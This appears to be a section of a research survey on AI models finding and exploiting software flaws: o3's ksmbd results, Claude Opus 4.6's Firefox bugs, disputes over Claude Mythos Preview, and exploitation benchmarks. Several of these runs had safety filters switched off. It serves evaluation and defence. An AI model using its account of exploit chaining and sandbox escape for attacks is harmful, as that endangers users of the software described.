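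o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan also counted 66 runs in which it reported no flaw and 28 false reports, although the three figures add up to 102. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs.

In another report from this larger test, Heelan found a similar flaw he had not known about. Two connections can share one login session. If one logs off, ksmbd releases the user's record even though the other may still be using it. To find this flaw, the model had to reason about two simultaneous sequences of events. From the report, Heelan also realised that his proposed repair for the first flaw was inadequate for a related reason. Some of o3's earlier reports had already described this problem.

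A low hit rate is less of a problem if runs are cheap. If each run has a probability p of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run has an 8% chance of success, 28 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success, but at 1% per run it takes about 230. Someone then has to separate the true reports from the false ones. At the rates in Heelan's smaller test, 28 runs would produce about two true reports and eight false ones, and in the larger test he put the ratio of useful results to noise at about 1 to 50. Heelan had the expertise to recognise the true report, and he concluded that o3 could make specialists much more productive but would not replace them.

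### Working with less human help

XBOW, a security start-up, tested its agent in bug bounties, where the company that receives a report decides whether to accept it. This was a more realistic test than a competition with planted flaws. In June 2025 XBOW announced that the agent ranked first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for many companies. The agent searched for flaws and produced evidence for them, and XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules on automated tools. First place does not mean that the agent could find harder flaws than the best people on the platform, because the leaderboard rewards the number of valid reports as well as their quality, and software can examine many websites at once.

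Claims like this are hard to compare because the amount of human work varies. Lbath and colleagues rate systems from A0 to A5 by what a person still has to do. At A3, a person still prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target alone, and at A5 it also chooses its targets. Having a person check the finished results does not lower the rating. Heelan's experiment was far from autonomous by this standard, because Heelan selected the code and the type of flaw.

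Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 agents had found, validated and patched flaws in real software without human intervention. They did not count the flaws planted for DARPA's competition.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, found flaws in much larger numbers. Before the release, Anthropic's researchers placed it in a virtual machine with ordinary debuggers and fuzzers. They gave it no specific instructions or specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The model found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source code, and people validated each one. According to SC Media, the model was looking for memory corruption in the latest versions of the projects, and Anthropic rated the flaws as high-severity.

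Outsiders could check little of this at first. A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) objected that Anthropic had described only three of the flaws, and doubted that an attacker could exploit the one in OpenSC. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), disagreed with the sceptics. He argued that this work suits language models unusually well because flaws follow patterns, there are many public examples to learn from, and a program's response shows whether a guess was right.

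The Firefox search provided better evidence, because Mozilla, the browser's maker, judged the results. Anthropic chose Firefox as a hard target that specialists had been testing for decades. Its researchers first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws, and it reproduced a high percentage of them. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, the researchers then asked it to find new ones in the current version of Firefox.

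They began with the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. After 20 minutes the model reported a use-after-free error. By the time people had validated it and filed a report, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, without checking each one or knowing whether it affected security. Over two weeks the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports.

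All 112 reports described real bugs, but most were not vulnerabilities. Mozilla issued 22 CVE records, and The Hacker News (2026) gives their ratings as 14 high, seven moderate and one low. The 14 high-severity flaws equalled almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox during 2025. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Mozilla describes the other 90 bugs as not security-sensitive. Some were failures of internal checks, of the kind fuzzers often find, but the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

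Mozilla had received enough worthless AI-written reports to be sceptical, but Anthropic's were useful, partly because they came with small test cases that Mozilla's engineers could run themselves. Some also included a patch proposed by the model. The engineers decided which bugs affected security, rated them and began adding fixes to the browser within hours. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148, in late February.

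### Why exploits lagged behind

Anthropic next asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws it had found. A successful exploit had to read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker might. The researchers ran the test several hundred times from different starting points and spent about $4,000. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for only two of the flaws.

Even those two would not have worked against an ordinary copy of Firefox, because the researchers had removed some of its protections, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking control of one part of the browser. A real attack would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox. Anthropic therefore judged the model much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

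Finding a memory error is easier than exploiting it because an agent needs only one input that makes the program misbehave, and a checking tool can immediately confirm success. To exploit the error, the agent has to control what happens afterwards, usually through several steps that must all work together. Some flaws also give an attacker too little control to be useful, so even a perfect exploit writer would not have succeeded with every one.

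Agents had stronger results against QuickJS, a JavaScript engine much smaller than the one in Firefox. In a 2026 experiment that Heelan describes in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, two agents wrote exploits for an unknown flaw in QuickJS and solved most of the challenges in under an hour each. They had no public exploit to copy, so Rohlf's objection to the 2024 study does not apply. Instead, they had to read the source code, use a debugger and learn from failed attempts.

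Anthropic thought the gap gave defenders an advantage, because they could use the model to find and fix flaws that it could rarely exploit. Anthropic did not expect the advantage to last very long. When its researchers repeated the Firefox test with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the number of working exploits rose from two to 181.

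## April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over what it showed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of what it could do in a cyberattack. The company instead gave access to a group of large firms and, it said, more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Some security experts took this as a warning and others as a sales pitch. They disagreed about how far the model was ahead of publicly available models, and about whether its advantage lay in finding flaws or in exploiting them.

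### Testing on unknown flaws

Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's existing tests. In tests on known flaws, a model might also remember the answer. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of old Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. The researchers therefore tested it mainly on zero-days, because a model cannot have read a description of a flaw that nobody has found. It may still recognise a familiar type of mistake, as a human expert would, but it has to work out where the mistake is.

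The drawback of testing models on undiscovered flaws is that nobody knows in advance how many there are. Testers can say that a model solved seven of Cybench's 40 tasks, but they can't say what share of the flaws in a program it found.

The researchers used the simple scaffold described earlier, in which many agents search isolated copies of a project in parallel and a final agent filters out trivial reports. Before each search, the model rated the project's files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that read data from the internet or handled logins might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files, and each took a different one to make it less likely that hundreds of them would report the same flaw. Outside specialists validated the most serious reports before Anthropic contacted the maintainers.

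The specialists gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed, and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this held for the rest, they had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. The rate might not apply to the rest, however, because Anthropic sent the findings it considered most serious for review first. If the 198 reports had been a random sample, the 89% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

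A much larger review has since supported the claim that most of the findings are real. Anthropic reported that, by 2 November 2026, outside firms had checked 6,376 findings from all its models and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The confirmed findings include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix, so the figure is a poor measure of how many matter to users.

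### Old flaws in well-tested code

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The faulty code tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived, and it contained two mistakes. One was a missing range check, which is normally harmless. The other was a write to an invalid memory address, which could happen only if a single number met two conditions that appear to contradict each other. A reviewer who noticed the second mistake could reasonably have dismissed it, but the missing check allowed an arithmetic overflow to make both conditions true at once. Random testing would be very unlikely to produce that combination. The thousand runs that uncovered this flaw cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

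The researchers also described a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, which had escaped detection in five million automated tests, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. FFmpeg numbers the pieces of each video frame and records the numbers in a table that reserves one value to mean "empty". It could confuse a real piece with an empty entry, but only in a frame with far more pieces than any normal video has. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. Their several hundred runs against FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also revealed other flaws.

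A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD was simpler and much more dangerous. A file-sharing service copied incoming data into a space too small for it, much like the surname mistake in the library example. Anyone who could reach the service over the internet could take complete control of the server without logging in. Mythos Preview found the flaw after scanning hundreds of files for several hours, and wrote a working exploit without human help. Carlini and colleagues suggest that experts can miss such flaws because they assume somebody has already checked the obvious places, whereas an automated search can cover every important file.

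### The Firefox test

Claude Opus 4.6 had already found hundreds of unknown flaws, so these discoveries alone would not have shown a large advance. The larger claim was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working attacks. In the Firefox test, it produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and gained partial control of the program in another 29 runs.

The 181 are successful runs, not different flaws. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the test supplied crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, grouped into 50 categories, and the model made five attempts from each, or 250 in total. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, whichever category it started from. Choosing the most promising crash was part of the task, so the model was right to settle on those two. But the result shows how reliably it could exploit two good candidates rather than how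 many flaws it could exploit.

Anthropic therefore repeated the test without crashes from those two flaws. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of this part of the system card, gives the results of both versions. "Full" means the model could run its own code, and "any" also includes runs where it gained only partial control.

| Model | All crashes: full | All crashes: any | Without the two flaws: full | Without the two flaws: any |
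|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

The harshest criticism of this test came in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post by the security consultant Davi Ottenheimer on the blog flyingpenguin. He objected that the test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the full browser, and left out the sandbox, as the earlier test of Opus 4.6 had, so none of the 181 exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. He added that another model had found the crashes and that Mozilla had already fixed the flaws. All of this is correct, and Anthropic had disclosed it.

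Ottenheimer also argued, too strongly, that Mythos Preview was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6 without the two easiest flaws. If the second version also had 250 runs, Mythos Preview had 11 full successes and Sonnet 4.6 had two. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50 if the runs were independent, but they probably weren't fully independent because they drew on the same few flaws. The gap in "any" success, 85.2% against 12.0%, is far too large to be due to chance. Mythos Preview could usually gain some control of the program, but it rarely gained full control without those two flaws.

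### Results outside Firefox

Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and graded the worst crash each run produced on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to a complete takeover of the program's execution. Each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first tier in 150 to 175 runs, the second in about 100, and the third in only one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the first two tiers and a few in the third and fourth. It also completely took over ten different programs, all fully patched.

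Ten successes in about 7,000 runs is a low rate, but the earlier models had none, and their single crashes at the third tier suggest they were not close to a takeover. This comparison doesn't depend on two favourable flaws or on crashes supplied by another model.

The model could also exploit fully protected operating systems in some circumstances. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Attackers often need several flaws because modern systems are designed to limit what each one allows, such as only reading protected memory. Carlini and colleagues also gave the model 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One complete exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Memorized information about these public flaws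 could have helped the model, but the researchers doubted this because it wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for unknown flaws.

Carlini and colleagues also reported attacks on web browsers with normal protections in place. One attack chained four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. These attacks partly address the objection to the Firefox test, but the researchers had worked with the model on the later stages of some of them. Outsiders also could not examine the exploits because the flaws were still unpatched.

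Expertise also seemed to matter less than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a program remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how often this succeeded.

Mythos Preview also failed at some tasks. It found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of protection stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely in several thousand scans. It found a flaw that let a program inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, but could not turn it into a working exploit. According to Anthropic, outside testers reported that it failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

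Ottenheimer concluded that the model succeeded where defences were missing and failed where they were present. The evidence from Linux is more mixed, since the model got past the protections when it started from an ordinary user's account but not when it attacked from outside. The FreeBSD exploit fits that conclusion better, because the standard protections did not cover the faulty code.

### Sealed records of unpublished flaws

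Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its reports and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, in this case with a standard algorithm called SHA-3. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash or create a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one from April. If they match, Anthropic had that exact report in April.

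Hashing the reports prevented Anthropic from inventing or improving its evidence afterwards, but a hash does not show that a report is correct. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hashed file could even be empty. Outsiders therefore had no way to judge the evidence in April.

Anthropic later turned the idea into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Before Anthropic contacts a maintainer, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it shows the project and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays but is marked as withdrawn. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared online, so they do not independently prove when the company had a finding.

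Outsiders can now examine some of the findings, including the FreeBSD flaw, a certificate-checking flaw in the cryptography library Botan, and a memory error in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. Most of the findings are still undisclosed.

There was a separate dispute over which model had found the FreeBSD flaw. The official notice, from March, credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic "using Claude", but did not specify the version. In flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), Ottenheimer questioned whether Mythos Preview had found it. Carlini wrote on 21 April to confirm that it had, and Ottenheimer corrected the post. Ottenheimer still considered the flaw poor evidence of a unique ability, because another company had exploited it with Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues had mentioned that result and pointed out that Opus 4.6, unlike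 Mythos Preview, had needed human guidance.

### AISLE's test of small models

The most widely cited evidence against Anthropic came from AISLE, a start-up that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or inexpensive models the faulty FreeBSD function and asking each to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that the competitive advantage lies in the system that selects code for a model and checks its reports, not in the model itself.

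The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Of the eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain of mistakes, though Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort took such reversals as evidence that no model is best at every security task.

These models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. AISLE had already picked the right function out of an entire operating system and explained what it did, and some prompts contained hints about the type of mistake. The models answered from reading the code alone and did not have to build a working exploit. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and lists several prominent sceptics who relied on AISLE's result, including the security expert Bruce Schneier. Fort had stated these limits and called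 the scores an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search.

A more serious problem was that the models often failed to recognize repaired code as safe. After a reader reported that one of the small models still flagged the repaired FreeBSD code as vulnerable, AISLE gave that code to seven models, most of them three times. They correctly called it safe in only six of 19 runs. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but three other models were wrong in all three of their runs.

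False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on a single function. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and five contain a flaw. A model that catches all five but raises a false alarm on 5% of the others would produce about 500 false reports, or 100 for every true one. In AISLE's test, the false-alarm rate was 68% on repaired code, which is probably harder to judge than ordinary code because it still looks like the faulty version. But even a far lower rate would overwhelm the people checking the reports.

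In response, AISLE's *System Over Model* introduced nano-analyzer, a simple open-source tool that uses small models to scan a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. An outside researcher then ran the tool with two open-weight models on about 50 files, as described in clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*. Both models appeared to have missed the flaw at first, but a second run complicated that result.

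AISLE also counted the security notices that FreeBSD had published that spring and credited three to itself and three to Anthropic. The count shows that a company using other models can find real flaws in the same software. It is not a fair comparison of the models, because the two companies may have spent very different amounts of money and expert time. AISLE's evidence weakens the idea that only Mythos Preview could have found the FreeBSD flaw. It has much less bearing on exploitation, which Fort accepted might depend more on having the strongest model.

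### The trial on curl

An independent maintainer could judge the model's findings after someone ran it on curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's founder Daniel Stenberg writes that he accepted an offer of access to the model, waited for weeks, and then agreed to let someone else run the scan. The report arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code.

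The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but the model had confirmed them itself. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. None of the reported flaws involved memory safety, so a tool such as AddressSanitizer could not have settled the five cases.

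Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But AI systems from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities with CVE records. Stenberg acknowledged that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software.

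Stenberg reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that by late May the curl project had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for its next release. At least some of them were probably in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned, so the scan seems to have missed flaws that other people found. This counts against the idea that Mythos Preview had made other tools obsolete, although one scan with an unknown token budget can't show how many flaws the model would have found with more runs.

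### What was new, according to Schneier and Epoch AI

Schneier became more sceptical over time about the model's ability to find flaws. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), he called the announcement a publicity exercise but agreed that the new models could write effective exploits without human help. He also saw a temporary advantage for defenders, as Anthropic had after testing Opus 4.6. He wrote that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's discoveries, which is a stronger claim than AISLE's first test supports.

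In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was "just not true". Schneier also criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. That criticism was fair, since outsiders could not examine most of the findings. But as a commenter pointed out, the lack of data also weakened Schneier's claim about Mythos, because Schneier could not show that the models were equally good without it.

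Three days later, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a more detailed answer, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

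Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. In other tests, both models scored too close to the maximum to show a real difference. AISI, which tested the model independently, found it a step up from earlier ones. Together with the OSS-Fuzz takeovers, this is strong evidence of a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

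The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities published for 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If companies spend far more on searching, they will find more flaws even if the model is no better than the previous one.

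Reports from the partners did not settle the question either, because none was a controlled comparison in which two models searched the same code on the same budget. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no new classes of flaw. Amazon's cloud division called it better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks praised the latest models in general, including OpenAI's.

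The OSS-Fuzz test comes closer, because every model made the same number of runs. Mythos Preview produced at least twice as many crashes in the lowest two tiers as Opus 4.6 did, though a crash is not necessarily a vulnerability. However, Ottenheimer notes that Mythos Preview's list price per token was five times as high. For the same money, a tester might have run Opus 4.6 several times at each entry point and found some of what it missed the first time. The test therefore suggests that Mythos Preview found more per run, but leaves open whether it found more per dollar.

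Epoch AI thought the practical gain in discovery might be in the quality of the reports. Cloudflare, another partner, had seen few false positives, and Stenberg had seen few among curl's ordinary bugs. A model that can write exploits can use them to test suspected flaws and discard false positives. It can also show that several minor flaws are serious when combined, which Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found useful for deciding what to fix first.

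## 2025 to 2026: Benchmarks built from real flaws

A fair comparison of two models needs the same code, the same budget and a known number of flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so Anthropic couldn't say what share of a program's flaws Mythos Preview had found. For the same reason, Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision (the share of their reports that are correct) rather than recall (the share of existing flaws that they report). Precision doesn't count missed flaws, so an agent that reports one easy flaw and misses a hundred others scores 100%.

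Testers can compute recall if they write the software themselves. For *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five web applications with 118 known flaws. General-purpose models that could use the applications but not read their code found 4% to 8% of the flaws, or 10% to 19% with professional testing tools. The researchers' company trains competing models, which is a reason for caution, and small applications built for a test may not resemble real ones.

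The usual alternative is to collect flaws that people have already found and repaired. The code is real, and the testers know at least one right answer. But the model's training data may include a description of the flaw, and an agent that finds a different real flaw may get no credit.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 memory-safety flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the source code from before the repair and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. This is much harder than a CTF puzzle, because half of the projects have more than 387,000 lines of code.

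The test software grades an answer by running the input on the program versions from just before and just after the patch, with an error-checking tool such as AddressSanitizer enabled. The agent succeeds if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one does not. If both crash, the input has probably triggered a different flaw.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model on the full set in 2025, succeeding on 17.9% of the tasks. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a subset of 300 when it could reason at length. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when given the descriptions and 3.5% without them.

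Those scores are now out of date. By spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough at this kind of task to write triggering inputs for some of the flaws in a later benchmark, ExploitGym. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends the test to 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw, prove it exists and repair it.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older tasks and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, which could be chance because it solved only eight of the 142 newer tasks. The comparison makes a very large effect from memorisation unlikely in those models but can't exclude a moderate one. It is also weak evidence about the models of 2026, whose training data probably covers the whole set, since the newest flaw dates from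 April 2025.

Some of the agents' wrong answers exposed unknown flaws. The agents had produced 759 inputs that crashed repaired versions, and 35 of these also crashed the latest version of the program. The researchers traced the 35 to nine flaws. They then ran two models on 431 projects without any descriptions and found 25 more zero-days. GPT-5, which had the higher benchmark score, found 22 of these and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. This is encouraging for the benchmark, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

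### ExploitGym

Turning an input that crashes a program into a working attack takes much more work. Anthropic writes that when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public benchmark of exploitation was hard enough to measure the model's ability. Two harder benchmarks appeared in May, both developed with some help from Anthropic.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the larger benchmark, with 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it does not have to discover the flaw itself. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have.

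An agent succeeds if it submits a flag that it can read only by running such code on the target machine, and if a second model, after reading the record of the run, judges that the agent used the intended flaw. The researchers ran the main test with standard protections switched off, then switched them on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Through another route | Solved again with protections on |
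|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13%. No model outside the table succeeded on more than 12 tasks. Opus 4.6's low score is consistent with the result of Anthropic's Firefox test, in which the model rarely turned a flaw into an exploit.

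When an agent captured a flag by another route, it had usually noticed an easier flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it had decided that the intended flaw was useless and looked for a new one. Mythos Preview was 8% ahead of GPT-5.5 when flags captured by any route counted, compared with 31% on the official measure. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the flag count may be the better guide to danger. The official measure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is.

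Anthropic's tests slightly favoured Mythos Preview because they used an extra file of instructions and only a judge based on Claude. People who checked 58 of that judge's verdicts by hand found two mistakes, both crediting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. At that rate, perhaps five of the 157 successes are wrong, far too few to explain the gap of 37. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate.

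The 17% is a share of all 898 flaws, and nobody knows how many of those an attacker could exploit. The number is at least 239, because the models together exploited that many when some longer runs are included. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview, the strongest model, was still adding successes well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 had stopped improving within 30 minutes.

To measure what the models could do, the researchers ran these tests under programmes that switch off safety filters for approved security work. They then restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, and the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent used a tool. Because the prompt described the task openly, the result doesn't show how well the filters would stop someone who disguised the purpose. Even without filters, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks and the open-weight GLM-5.1 declined 23.

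### ExploitBench

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far a model got. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 levels in five groups, from running the faulty line of code to taking full control. It tests models on 41 V8 flaws with the normal protections on. The agent receives the patch, so these are N-days. Each model gets three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use per attempt, and gets credit for every level it reaches in any attempt.

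Automatic checks determine which levels an agent has reached. For example, the test software puts a new random number in memory that the agent should be unable to read, and checks whether the exploit returns it. No model has to judge the result, and an agent can't pass by merely claiming success.

The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each stage. V8's sandbox is meant to confine damage to V8's own data.

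| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Full control | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

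A test of full control alone would have given the last four models the same score of zero, hiding the difference between Kimi K2.6, which could only trigger flaws, and GPT-5.5, which escaped the sandbox twice. GPT-5.5 did gain full control once, when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview's main obstacle was leaving the sandbox. It escaped in 21 cases and gained full control in 18 of them. Its 123 attempts cost $204 each, or about $25,000 in total, which is roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited.

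Hints during the run raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to eight, and many more of its runs ended early because of connection failures.

Scores have since risen. The Decoder reports that on the benchmark's leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 levels without hints. The *ExploitBench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 78%. It is unclear whether this is the share of flaws fully exploited or the average share of levels reached, but Mythos Preview was well below 78% on both.

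With protections on, Mythos Preview fully exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% (17 of 185) of those in ExploitGym. ExploitGym withheld the patch, allowed one attempt with a time limit, and turned the protections on only for tasks the model had already solved without them. It also included some flaws found by fuzzers, which are often harder to exploit. Neither percentage measures how often the model can exploit V8 flaws in general.

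### SEC-bench Pro

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests discovery and gives the agent less help than CyberGym does. The benchmark has 344 repaired flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of error it should cause, but does not receive a description of the flaw. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw, and may not use a fuzzer.

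The grader runs each input on three versions of the program: the flawed one, the repaired one, and the latest. If only the flawed version crashes, the agent has very probably hit the intended flaw. A crash in the latest version suggests a different flaw, perhaps a zero-day, because the developers have already repaired the intended one. Sometimes the repaired version crashes and the latest does not, for instance because the first repair left a closely related mistake. A language model therefore compares the location and type of each crash with the intended flaw before deciding whether the agent hit it.

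This procedure found two zero-days in V8 and a flaw in SpiderMonkey that somebody else had already reported. One of the V8 flaws let an attacker escape the sandbox, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it.

GPT-5.5 found 201 of the 344 flaws (58%). It did much better on Linux (77%) than on V8 (48%) or SpiderMonkey (44%). Opus 4.6 found 106, but ran out of time on 208 tasks. On the tasks it finished, it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on all three programs, probably in part because it tended to finish the easier ones. The best of the three open-weight models, GLM-5, found 13.

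Lee and colleagues also measured how much simpler grading would have changed the scores. Counting any crash of the flawed version would have raised GPT-5.5's total on V8 from 49 to 58 and Opus 4.6's from 23 to 42, making the weaker model look much closer to the stronger one. A before-and-after comparison like CyberGym's was too strict and rejected 204 of the 464 valid successes across all models. Lee and colleagues used a stricter rule than CyberGym does, rejecting an input if the repaired program ended with any error. CyberGym probably rejects a smaller share, but its scores may still understate the strongest agents. The three-version judge wrongly rejected 13 successes and wrongly accepted four.

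Agents with internet access could also look up the answers. In early runs, some downloaded the exact patch or the original triggering input. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 in the final runs, which had no internet access. The researchers changed the grading between the two sets of runs, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the loss of internet access.

### SWE-Test

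All the benchmarks so far start from a list of known flaws. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Test* that such a list gives a biased measure of discovery because it omits undiscovered flaws. They instead test whether a model can work out what input will make a program run a particular piece of code, a skill that discovery depends on.

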